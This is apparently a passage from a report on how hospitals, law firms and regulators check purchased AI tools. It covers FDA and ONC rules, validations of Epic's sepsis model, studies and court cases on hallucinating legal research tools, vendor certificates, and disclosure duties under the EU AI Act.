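The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. According to the National Law Review, the new text no longer cites time-critical decisions as something that by itself makes software a device. It also no longer strictly rules out risk scores, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

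The FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives one recommendation instead of several, but lawyers interpret the change differently. Arnold & Porter reads it as enforcement discretion, where the FDA does not intend to apply the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase the agency leaves undefined. Cooley reads the guidance as allowing such software to fall outside the definition of a device. The difference could matter to a vendor later because the FDA's enforcement policy is easier to change than a statute.

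Some tools warn nurses that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such a tool produces a risk score for an urgent decision, and under the previous guidance both features counted against an exemption. Its vendor now has a better case for exemption, but must still let clinicians review the reasons for an alert, which is hard if the score combines a hundred inputs. The vendor normally decides for itself whether the tool is exempt and does not have to ask the FDA first. In April 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from the company Prenosis through the De Novo route, so hospitals can buy both reviewed and unreviewed products with much the same purpose.

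### The disclosure rule for record systems and its repeal

Many predictive tools reach hospitals inside the electronic record system. For these tools, another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), created a partial substitute for device review. ONC certifies record systems. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified systems to take part in Medicare's programmes for exchanging health data. From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required vendors of certified systems to publish a model card disclosing "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supplied.

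The rule listed 31 attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rules, says they included who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, how the developer had validated it and who would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, also lists descriptions of the training and test data, unsuitable uses, and whether the tool used particular demographic data. Users had to be able to open a plain-language version of this information from within the record system. In *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024), Arnold & Porter expected the rule to cover sepsis predictors and probably large language models used to support decisions.

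Vendors wrote these descriptions themselves, and ONC set no minimum accuracy. A hospital could still compare the descriptions with its own results or notice, before using a tool on children, that the developer had trained it only on adults.

ONC then proposed abolishing the model card requirement as part of HTI-5, a broader deregulation that would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). The final rule of October 2026 is milder overall, removing 14 criteria and revising seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). But it still abolished the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). It also ended vendors' duty to manage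 the risks of their predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to a review by GAO, Congress's audit office (*Department of Health and Human Services*), so the disclosure duty has only a few weeks left.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first point is probably true but a weak reason for repeal. As some commenters pointed out, the people who most needed the cards were the hospital's purchasing and safety staff. A large majority of commenters opposed the change. The argument about the FDA is also weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because the FDA had just widened the range of decision support it does not review.

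The nondiscrimination rule requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out whether its decision tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Vendors had to disclose the use of such traits in the model card. From 28 December the hospital still has this duty but must ask the vendor for the information, and the vendor can decline unless their contract requires disclosure.

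### Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

A hospital that wants its own evidence usually begins by back-testing the tool on past patients' records, much as a bank validator tests a model on past loans. This is cheap, but the results can be misleading. For example, a blood result may be stamped with the time a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it two hours later. The tool then appears to give warnings earlier than it could have in practice.

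In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients, but staff do not see its output. After some weeks or months, the hospital compares the output with what happened to the patients. This tests the tool's connection to the hospital's live data as well as the model. Hiding the output also stops the tool from affecting its own results. When doctors can see a correct warning and act on it, the patient may never become seriously ill, and the warning will then look like a false alarm in the records.

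*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running imaging models inside hospitals, now installed at six Canadian institutions. Clinicians see a model's results only after the model has passed a silent trial and has a label covering its intended use, its performance by subgroup and its known failures. An audit of the models waiting for clinical use found that some lacked files they needed to run, and that one label named the wrong type of scan.

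At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models ran automatically on X-ray films of the heart's arteries in June and July 2026. Of 607 jobs, 92 failed, all because the files retrieved for the patient did not include the kind of image the model needed. A test on a prepared set of images would not have revealed this problem, because someone would have selected the right images beforehand.

Clinicians in Montreal also rated the models' reports, and 78% of the 638 ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of accuracy, because the ratings covered only 15% of reports and clinicians looked more often at flagged or disputed cases. A comparison with ultrasound in 207 patients at two of the hospitals provides better evidence. One model, which estimates how well the heart pumps, identified patients with clearly reduced function with an AUROC of 0.90 (0.5 is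 chance and 1.0 is perfect). It performed worse when the blockage causing the illness was in the right coronary artery. A hospital could run the same comparison on a vendor's closed product if the vendor let it collect the output without displaying it, but the hospital could not look for missing files.

Some faults appear only when a hospital records each use of an AI model. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard record with nine fields, including the model version, the inputs, the output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. They tried it with a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern, where doctors had complained about alarms just after admission. The logs for 212 patients showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at much the same rate for patients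 who later deteriorated and for those who remained stable. The hospital then stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

The Bern logs also revealed a more dangerous fault. The longer a patient had gone without a new laboratory test, the lower the predicted risk became, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside had noticed, because a missing alarm, unlike one that rings too often, gives doctors no reason to investigate.

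Records of human decisions can be equally informative. Medicare is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports figures for Texas from records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. The AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the requests the AI had not approved. Without these figures, nobody outside the programme would have known how often clinicians and the AI disagreed, though the figures do not prove that the clinicians were right.

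### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a purchased medical model examined a sepsis warning model from Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital record systems. Epic developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a form of logistic regression, like the simple credit model in the bank example, and repeatedly calculates a score from data in the patient's record. Epic did not put it through FDA review. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and Epic told customers that its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

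In June 2021, Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a test of Epic's sepsis model. They used the model's scores from 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using criteria based on those of two federal health agencies, and counted only scores from before its onset. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the table gives the results for 6.

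| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 33%. It flagged 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case of sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught, and only 183 of the 843 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in good time.

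The AUROC was 0.63, meaning the model would score a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and that they had used a low threshold. A low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wanted to assess many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would do better with a higher one, which would cause fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed out that customers could see the full formula, its inputs and its accuracy measurements.

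The point about thresholds is fair for the 6,128 false alarms, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than the 1,709 cases the model did miss. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds. Epic's remark about the formula matters because customers had more than black-box access to the model, yet many used it for years before anyone published a large independent test. The missing evidence was about how the formula performed on other hospitals' patients, and collecting it required scores, outcomes and researchers with time to compare them.

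Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably comes from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic had relied on billing codes to identify sepsis, and these depend on what doctors recognise and record. Its model's inputs also included signs that doctors were already treating an infection, such as orders for antibiotics. A model like this can score well by detecting what doctors already suspect.

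A second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, tested this explanation on more than 77,000 hospital stays in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). Epic's model performed well when they counted scores from the whole stay, including those from after the patient had developed sepsis. The AUROC was 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Performance was close to chance when they also excluded scores from after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection, leaving only the period when a warning would have been most useful.

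Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the sepsis model's accuracy varied considerably among nine hospitals in a single network and was lower where sepsis was more common. But a randomised trial with 598 patients at a Cleveland emergency department found that showing the model's warning to doctors and pharmacists cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. A mediocre predictor can still help if it prompts a quick response from staff who would otherwise be busy elsewhere. This is a reason to measure patient outcomes as well as accuracy, though a hospital should not assume that it will get Cleveland's result with its own staff.

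Epic released a substantially revised model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' own orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address several of the Michigan team's criticisms. But if each hospital trains its own version, one hospital's validation is weaker evidence for the next. The Michigan and nine-hospital studies tested the original model, so their results do not show how any particular local version performs.

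### Who has the staff to do this

Michigan could test Epic's model because its hospital belongs to a research university. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, used a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals to measure how common such testing was. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the vendor of their record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to have done local tests.

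The following year's survey was more encouraging, with about 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 and around four in five of those saying they had evaluated it for accuracy. But hospitals reported this themselves, and "evaluated" can mean anything from a silent trial to a few hours of checking in a spreadsheet. The practical demands are also considerable. Kadoury and colleagues found daily operations harder than the work on the models, because each site needed powerful processors and its own connections to the hospital's network and image archive. Four of their six institutions were still using the platform mainly on old images.

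Small rural hospitals may be the least able to test a product and have the most need to, because their patients probably differ from those at the large centres where developers tend to get their data. Such a hospital could share a testing team with its neighbours, or rely on results from a hospital with similar patients, equipment and ways of working. Either option is better than trusting the vendor's average performance figures, but neither would catch a fault in the hospital's own data feed.

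The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, tried to set a common standard in September 2025 by publishing guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety incidents, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a product, check the product locally before use, and monitor it more closely where an error could do more harm.

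The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals can ignore it without losing their accreditation. The two organisations planned to add detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification for hospitals. This certification would cover how a hospital manages its AI, not whether any particular tool works. Its value to patients would depend largely on whether assessors ask for the results of local tests or accept a written policy to run them.

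## How AI tools for lawyers are checked without a product regulator

Individual lawyers do most of the checking of legal AI tools. No government agency clears a legal research tool before a law firm buys it, and no examiner later asks the firm how it validated the product. Lawyers' regulators set duties for the person who signs the work, and those duties are the same whether software or a trainee made the mistake. A few researchers test products from the outside, and opponents and judges find some of the remaining mistakes in court.

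### What the lawyer has to check

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model conduct rules that most states have adopted in some form. In July 2024, its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how those rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is only advisory, because each state enforces its own rules.

The duty of competence requires a lawyer to understand roughly what a tool can and cannot do, and to check its output. The duty of confidentiality requires her to consider who else might see what she types. If the tool learns from users' input, she needs the client's informed consent, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. The duty of supervision applies to a firm's managers, who "must establish clear policies" on the use of generative AI, according to the opinion as quoted by Vaquill, a legal data company.

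The committee wrote that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (GAI is generative AI), and that tools designed for legal work may need less. In its example, a lawyer who uses software to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already compared its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found them accurate. This is similar to a bank's validation, on a small scale. But the committee gave no sample size, and the test result may no longer hold after the vendor changes the model.

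English judges have been stricter about research. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court held that lawyers who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. It added that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures to make sure lawyers complied.

Some American rule-makers have since added AI or citation checks to their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court-rule amendment requiring filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* reports that California is considering AI amendments to its conduct rules and that Florida has already made some. It argues that the old duty of supervision already covers AI. Vaquill reports that the Fifth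 Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it. An explicit rule may make a false citation easier to punish, but none of these rules requires a vendor to show how well its product works.

### What a citation check finds

Suppose an employment lawyer asks a research tool whether a clause in her client's contract is enforceable, and the answer cites six judgments. She has to check that each judgment exists, supports the point and is still good law.

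*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains what each of these checks requires. Software can do the first. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, offers a service that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. For the second, someone has to read the judgment. The third requires a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision.

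Even if all six judgments pass, the answer may be wrong because the tool missed a seventh, in which a higher court refused to enforce the same kind of clause. Nothing in the answer points to that judgment, so the lawyer will not find it by reading the other six more carefully. A citator may lead her to it if the seventh judgment discusses one of the six. Otherwise she has to do the search that the tool was meant to save her.

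A citation check measures precision, the share of results that are right, but not recall, the share of relevant judgments that the tool found. To measure recall, an auditor needs questions for which experts have already listed the relevant judgments, and such lists are expensive to make.

A tool that drafts briefs can also leave out arguments. Hicks describes 2026 research in which Harvey, a legal AI company, tested AI-written briefs. Even the best models sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. Hicks's remedy is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

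### The Stanford study

The best-known independent test of legal research tools dates from spring 2024. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, was then advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its rival Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed to avoid hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's own content. Both companies' products used retrieval-augmented generation, the same design as the law firm's research tool described earlier.

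*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products on 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose them to suit the results. They typed the questions into each product's chat window and graded the answers by hand.

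An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources for its main points, and as accurate if it was correct and properly supported. An answer that links to a real case can therefore still count as hallucinated. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case that another judge had decided.

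The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall rate of hallucination, but Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate down largely by not giving full answers. It searched only practical guides by the company's own lawyers, and these guides did not cover many of the questions. The length of Westlaw's answers partly explains its high rate. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

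The grading involved judgment. When a fourth person regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades, the new grades matched the originals 85% of the time. A partly complete answer also counted as correct if everything in it was true, so the study, like a citation check, provides little information about omissions.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, an error that even a careful lawyer would have missed. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software added citations after the model had written the text, and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a safeguard against bad citations was making it harder to spot the claims most likely to be false.

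Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI from that company. The refusals left the researchers little choice but to use a collection of practice guides in place of a case-law tool, though it was reasonable to object to the substitution. Thomson Reuters gave them access after the results came out, and they tested the Westlaw tool in late May and issued a new version of the study in June.

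Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90% on the kinds of question its customers ask. Outsiders cannot compare that figure with the study's without seeing the questions and grading rules behind it. When LexisNexis released a new version of its product, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That promise covers only whether the link leads to a real document, not whether the document supports the answer.

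These rates are out of date. LexisNexis had replaced the version in the study by June 2024, and Westlaw's tool apparently ran on GPT-4, which is several generations old. But the study appeared in a journal in 2025, and in June 2026 UNC Law Library was still giving 17% to 33% as the hallucination rate for such systems. A firm choosing a product today could reuse the study's questions and definitions but should ignore its scores.

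### The Vals reports and the missing vendors

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has published two larger comparisons. The first, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, including summarising documents and editing contracts. It tested products from Thomson Reuters, vLex, Harvey and Vecflow, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that eight law firms supplied sample questions and documents. Lawyers still beat the products at editing contracts and at research in American company filings.

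The second report, from October 2025, is more like the Stanford study. Vals AI put 200 questions on American law to ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a control group of lawyers, according to its *Industry Reports*. All four products scored higher than the lawyers, and their average scores were within four points of one another, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

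Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* reports that the specialist products led ChatGPT by six points on authoritativeness. That matters to a lawyer who has to verify the answer. According to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025), the lawyers did better by an average of nine points on four of the ten question types. These questions tended to need judgment or involve the law of several jurisdictions.

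The largest vendors are missing from the October results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from the February report, keeping its product only in the legal research test.

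The vendors may have had a fair objection, because Vals tested the products without follow-up questions or the features that lawyers would use in practice. But if vendors can withdraw before publication, they can keep bad scores private, and the published scores will probably make the market look better than it is. There appears to be no 2026 edition of the legal research report. Harvey's test of briefs is newer, but Harvey sells legal AI itself.

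Contracts can also limit independent testing. Magesh and colleagues found that legal AI products had far more restrictive terms of use than AI products in other fields. Some software contracts also forbid customers to publish benchmark results, a restriction known as a DeWitt clause. A law firm bound by such a clause could test its research tool and stop using it, but could not publish the results to warn other firms.

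### What confidentiality keeps from an auditor

The intensive-care unit in Bern found faults in its warning model by studying logs of its output. A law firm's logs can show what lawyers asked, which judgments the tool retrieved and what it answered. These logs could therefore be equally useful, but the lawyers' questions contain facts about their clients.

The duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, so a firm will usually need the client's consent before it shows an AI tool's logs to an outsider. Privilege covers less, but losing it by showing the logs to an auditor can do more harm, because the client's opponent may then be able to demand them. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor helps but may not preserve privilege. American courts tend to extend privilege only to outsiders whose help the lawyer needs to advise the client, and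 a software auditor may not qualify.

The law is also unsettled on how far privilege protects conversations with AI. A federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). A lawyer using a product under a confidentiality agreement probably has a stronger claim to privilege than a client who consults a public chatbot alone, but the ruling gives firms another reason to keep few logs.

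A legal query can identify a client even after names are removed. Suppose a lawyer asked whether a nurse in a small Ohio town, dismissed two days after reporting a drug error, could still sue after signing a release. An auditor needs most of those details to judge the answer, but they could also identify the client. Many firms therefore prefer vendors that delete queries quickly. This protects clients, but nobody may be able to reconstruct the tool's answer after a mistake.

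Instead of the logs, an auditor can use invented questions, or old cases if the clients consent. The firm can also share totals, such as how often its lawyers corrected an answer. None of these fully replaces the logs, because invented questions are usually tidier than real ones and the clients who consent may not be typical.

### What court sanctions reveal

Courts have become the main public source of evidence about failures. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has tracked such decisions since 2025 in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

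New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible, though he may still add older decisions as he finds them. Lawyers may also be catching more invented cases before filing, while subtler errors go unnoticed.

Charlotin's total counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. When Vaquill analysed the database on 12 October, it held 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American cases involving lawyers had risen from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 so far in 2026. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so these counts cannot give an error rate.

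The cases also can't be used to rank products, because courts named the tool in only 117 of the 587 involving lawyers. ChatGPT was the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 cases involved products sold to lawyers. In one of them, *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". That warning is in tension with the ABA committee's view that tools designed for legal work may need less checking.

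British figures have similar limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents, and classes only 18% of them as involving lawyers or their teams. A firm that audits only its approved research product could miss the source of an error. According to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior crown prosecutor recently cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer to an internet search.

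Written policies do not reliably prevent these failures. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief that attributed invented quotations to real cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out the error, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not sanction the firm.

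Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, published an analysis of 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which 90% of the law firms were solo practices or small firms. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up most of the profession. Large firms appear in such cases too. Advocate Magazine's *AI in the courts* quotes a ruling that sanctioned K&L Gates and another firm for an unchecked AI-assisted brief and for the defective revision that followed.

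Opposing lawyers often do the checking in these cases. In one New York case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case in a brief, and they are paid to do it. But they see only what a lawyer files, so they don't check letters of advice. A client who drops a good claim because the research tool missed a judgment may never learn of the error.

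## What vendors hand over: documents, certificates and contract rights

Few professional firms can test a product as thoroughly as the Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis model or the Stanford researchers tested legal research tools. Most start by reviewing a file of documents from the vendor, and some do little more than that. A typical file has five items, but independent reviewers normally check only two of them, the security report and the management certificate.

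| Item | What it attests | Who checked it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | The model's purpose, known limits and scores on the developer's tests | Usually the developer alone, sometimes with invited testers | The vendor's own product, the firm's use of it and most details of the training data |
| Security report (SOC 2) | That the vendor's controls over security, and sometimes over privacy or availability, meet set criteria | An accountancy firm paid by the vendor | Whether the model's answers are right |
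| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | That the vendor has policies, risk assessments and internal audits for its AI | A certification body paid by the vendor | Any minimum level of accuracy |
| Validation summary | How the product performed in certain tests | Usually the vendor's own staff | The raw data, abandoned tests and often the results for subgroups |
| Completed questionnaire | The vendor's answers to the firm's questions | Nobody, unless the firm asks for proof | Anything the firm did not ask |

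A model card describes a model, and a system card also covers the safeguards around it. Both normally come from the developer. In the lending example, the card would cover the rented language model but not the vendor's instructions to it or the credit score that uses its output. The bank might find the model's results on general exams in the card, but not how often it misreads a self-employed plumber's bank statements.

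SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the vendor had designed suitable controls as of a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, which makes it much better evidence. Either way, the buyer needs to read the scope. A vendor may "carve out" a supplier, which means the accountant does not test that supplier's controls. If the vendor has carved out the model developer, the report covers the vendor's staff and servers but not the company that runs the model.

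The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to obtain the model developer's SOC 2 and ISO reports, confirm that these cover the systems used for training and deployment, and find out whether the developer fixed earlier problems.

The validation summary is the only item in the file likely to include the product's own error rates, but those rates may rest on very few cases. Suppose a vendor reports that its software finds 95% of bleeds on head scans. If that figure comes from finding 38 of 40 bleeds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. A hospital also needs to know which version the vendor tested, where the scans came from and which scans the vendor excluded.

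The questionnaire is the easiest item for a vendor to fill with reassuring answers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American healthcare organisations and their suppliers, warns in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) that buyers who rely only on standard questionnaires and security certificates may end up with products that later lose accuracy or prove biased. One of the guide's own sample questions is whether the vendor implements "Responsible AI principles". Any vendor can answer yes, so the guide also tells the hospital to ask for evidence. A request for a particular document, such as the latest penetration test summary, is harder to satisfy with a general assurance.

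### Why a certified vendor can have a high error rate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for how organisations manage AI. To get a certificate, a company must have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, set objectives, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. The certification body usually returns every year to check that this continues. The standard does not set a maximum error rate, which would be difficult because it covers makers of products as different as chatbots and tumour detectors.

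Suppose the vendor of the hospital's summary tool has such a certificate. One of the vendor's objectives is that no more than 5% of summaries should omit an important fact, such as a drug allergy. The vendor tests the tool on 1,000 patient records, 900 of ordinary length and 100 very long. The tool omits an important fact from 18 of the ordinary records (2%) and 22 of the very long ones (22%), because it leaves out part of a long history. The total is 40 failures in 1,000, or 4%, so the vendor has met its objective. The certification auditor confirms that the vendor set a target, ran the test and kept the results.

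A kidney clinic then buys the tool. Its patients have been ill for years, and 60% of them have very long records. If the tool performs as it did in the vendor's test on each type of record, it will omit an important fact from 14% of the clinic's summaries (0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 2%). The certificate is still valid, and the vendor has not lied. The clinic could have predicted the problem from the two separate error rates, but the average alone would have misled it.

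The certificate is some evidence of how the vendor will respond to errors, because a vendor with a working complaints process is more likely to record the clinic's problem and fix it. The clinic still needs other evidence about how many errors to expect.

### How much model developers disclose

A vendor that rents its model from a developer can pass on only what the developer has told it or what it has learned by testing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. In this latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

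The average had been 58 in 2024, but developers' behaviour changed less than this fall suggests. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and added four companies, all of which scored below average. Still, some developers became less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

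Training data was among the topics on which developers disclosed least. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. If a model has already seen the questions in a bar exam, a high score on its model card may reflect memory more than legal ability, and a law firm could expect worse results on its clients' new problems. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations.

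In Stanford CRFM's summary of results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six developers, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher overall than the rest, and earned about five times as many points on average for information about the data, computing and other resources behind the model. Business customers may get more information because they ask for more, although one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a developer focused on businesses.

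The Index measures public disclosure, so a vendor with a confidentiality agreement may know more than the scores suggest. It also covers models their developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the scores are a better guide to each company's disclosure habits than to its current model cards.

A vendor can avoid some of this secrecy by using a model whose weights anyone can download. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. An auditor could have full white-box access to such a model and still lack the most useful outside-the-box material.

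### What the AI Act makes suppliers tell each other

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give some of this information to companies that intend to build those models into their own systems. For models already on the market at that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

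At a minimum, Annex XII of the Act requires the developer to describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. The developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected that data. A vendor in the EU should therefore be able to learn a model's size even if the developer does not publish it.

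Test results are not on the minimum list. The developer must include them in a fuller file, which it gives to regulators on request. A vendor could still argue that it needs some results, because Article 53 also requires the information to give vendors a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

For high-risk systems, such as the credit score in the lending example, vendors and their suppliers must also make the written agreement described earlier. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. It exempts suppliers who offer components other than AI models to the public under free and open-source licences. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, which would particularly help small vendors with little power to negotiate their own.

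The Act leaves much of the agreement's content open. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that a vendor may demand only what it needs to meet a specific obligation under the Act, but can ask for more when the supplier's component has more influence on the system's risks. On this test, the lending vendor would have a strong claim to evidence of how accurately the language model reads financial documents, because misreading an income produces a wrong score. Its claim to details about abilities the lending system doesn't use would be weaker.

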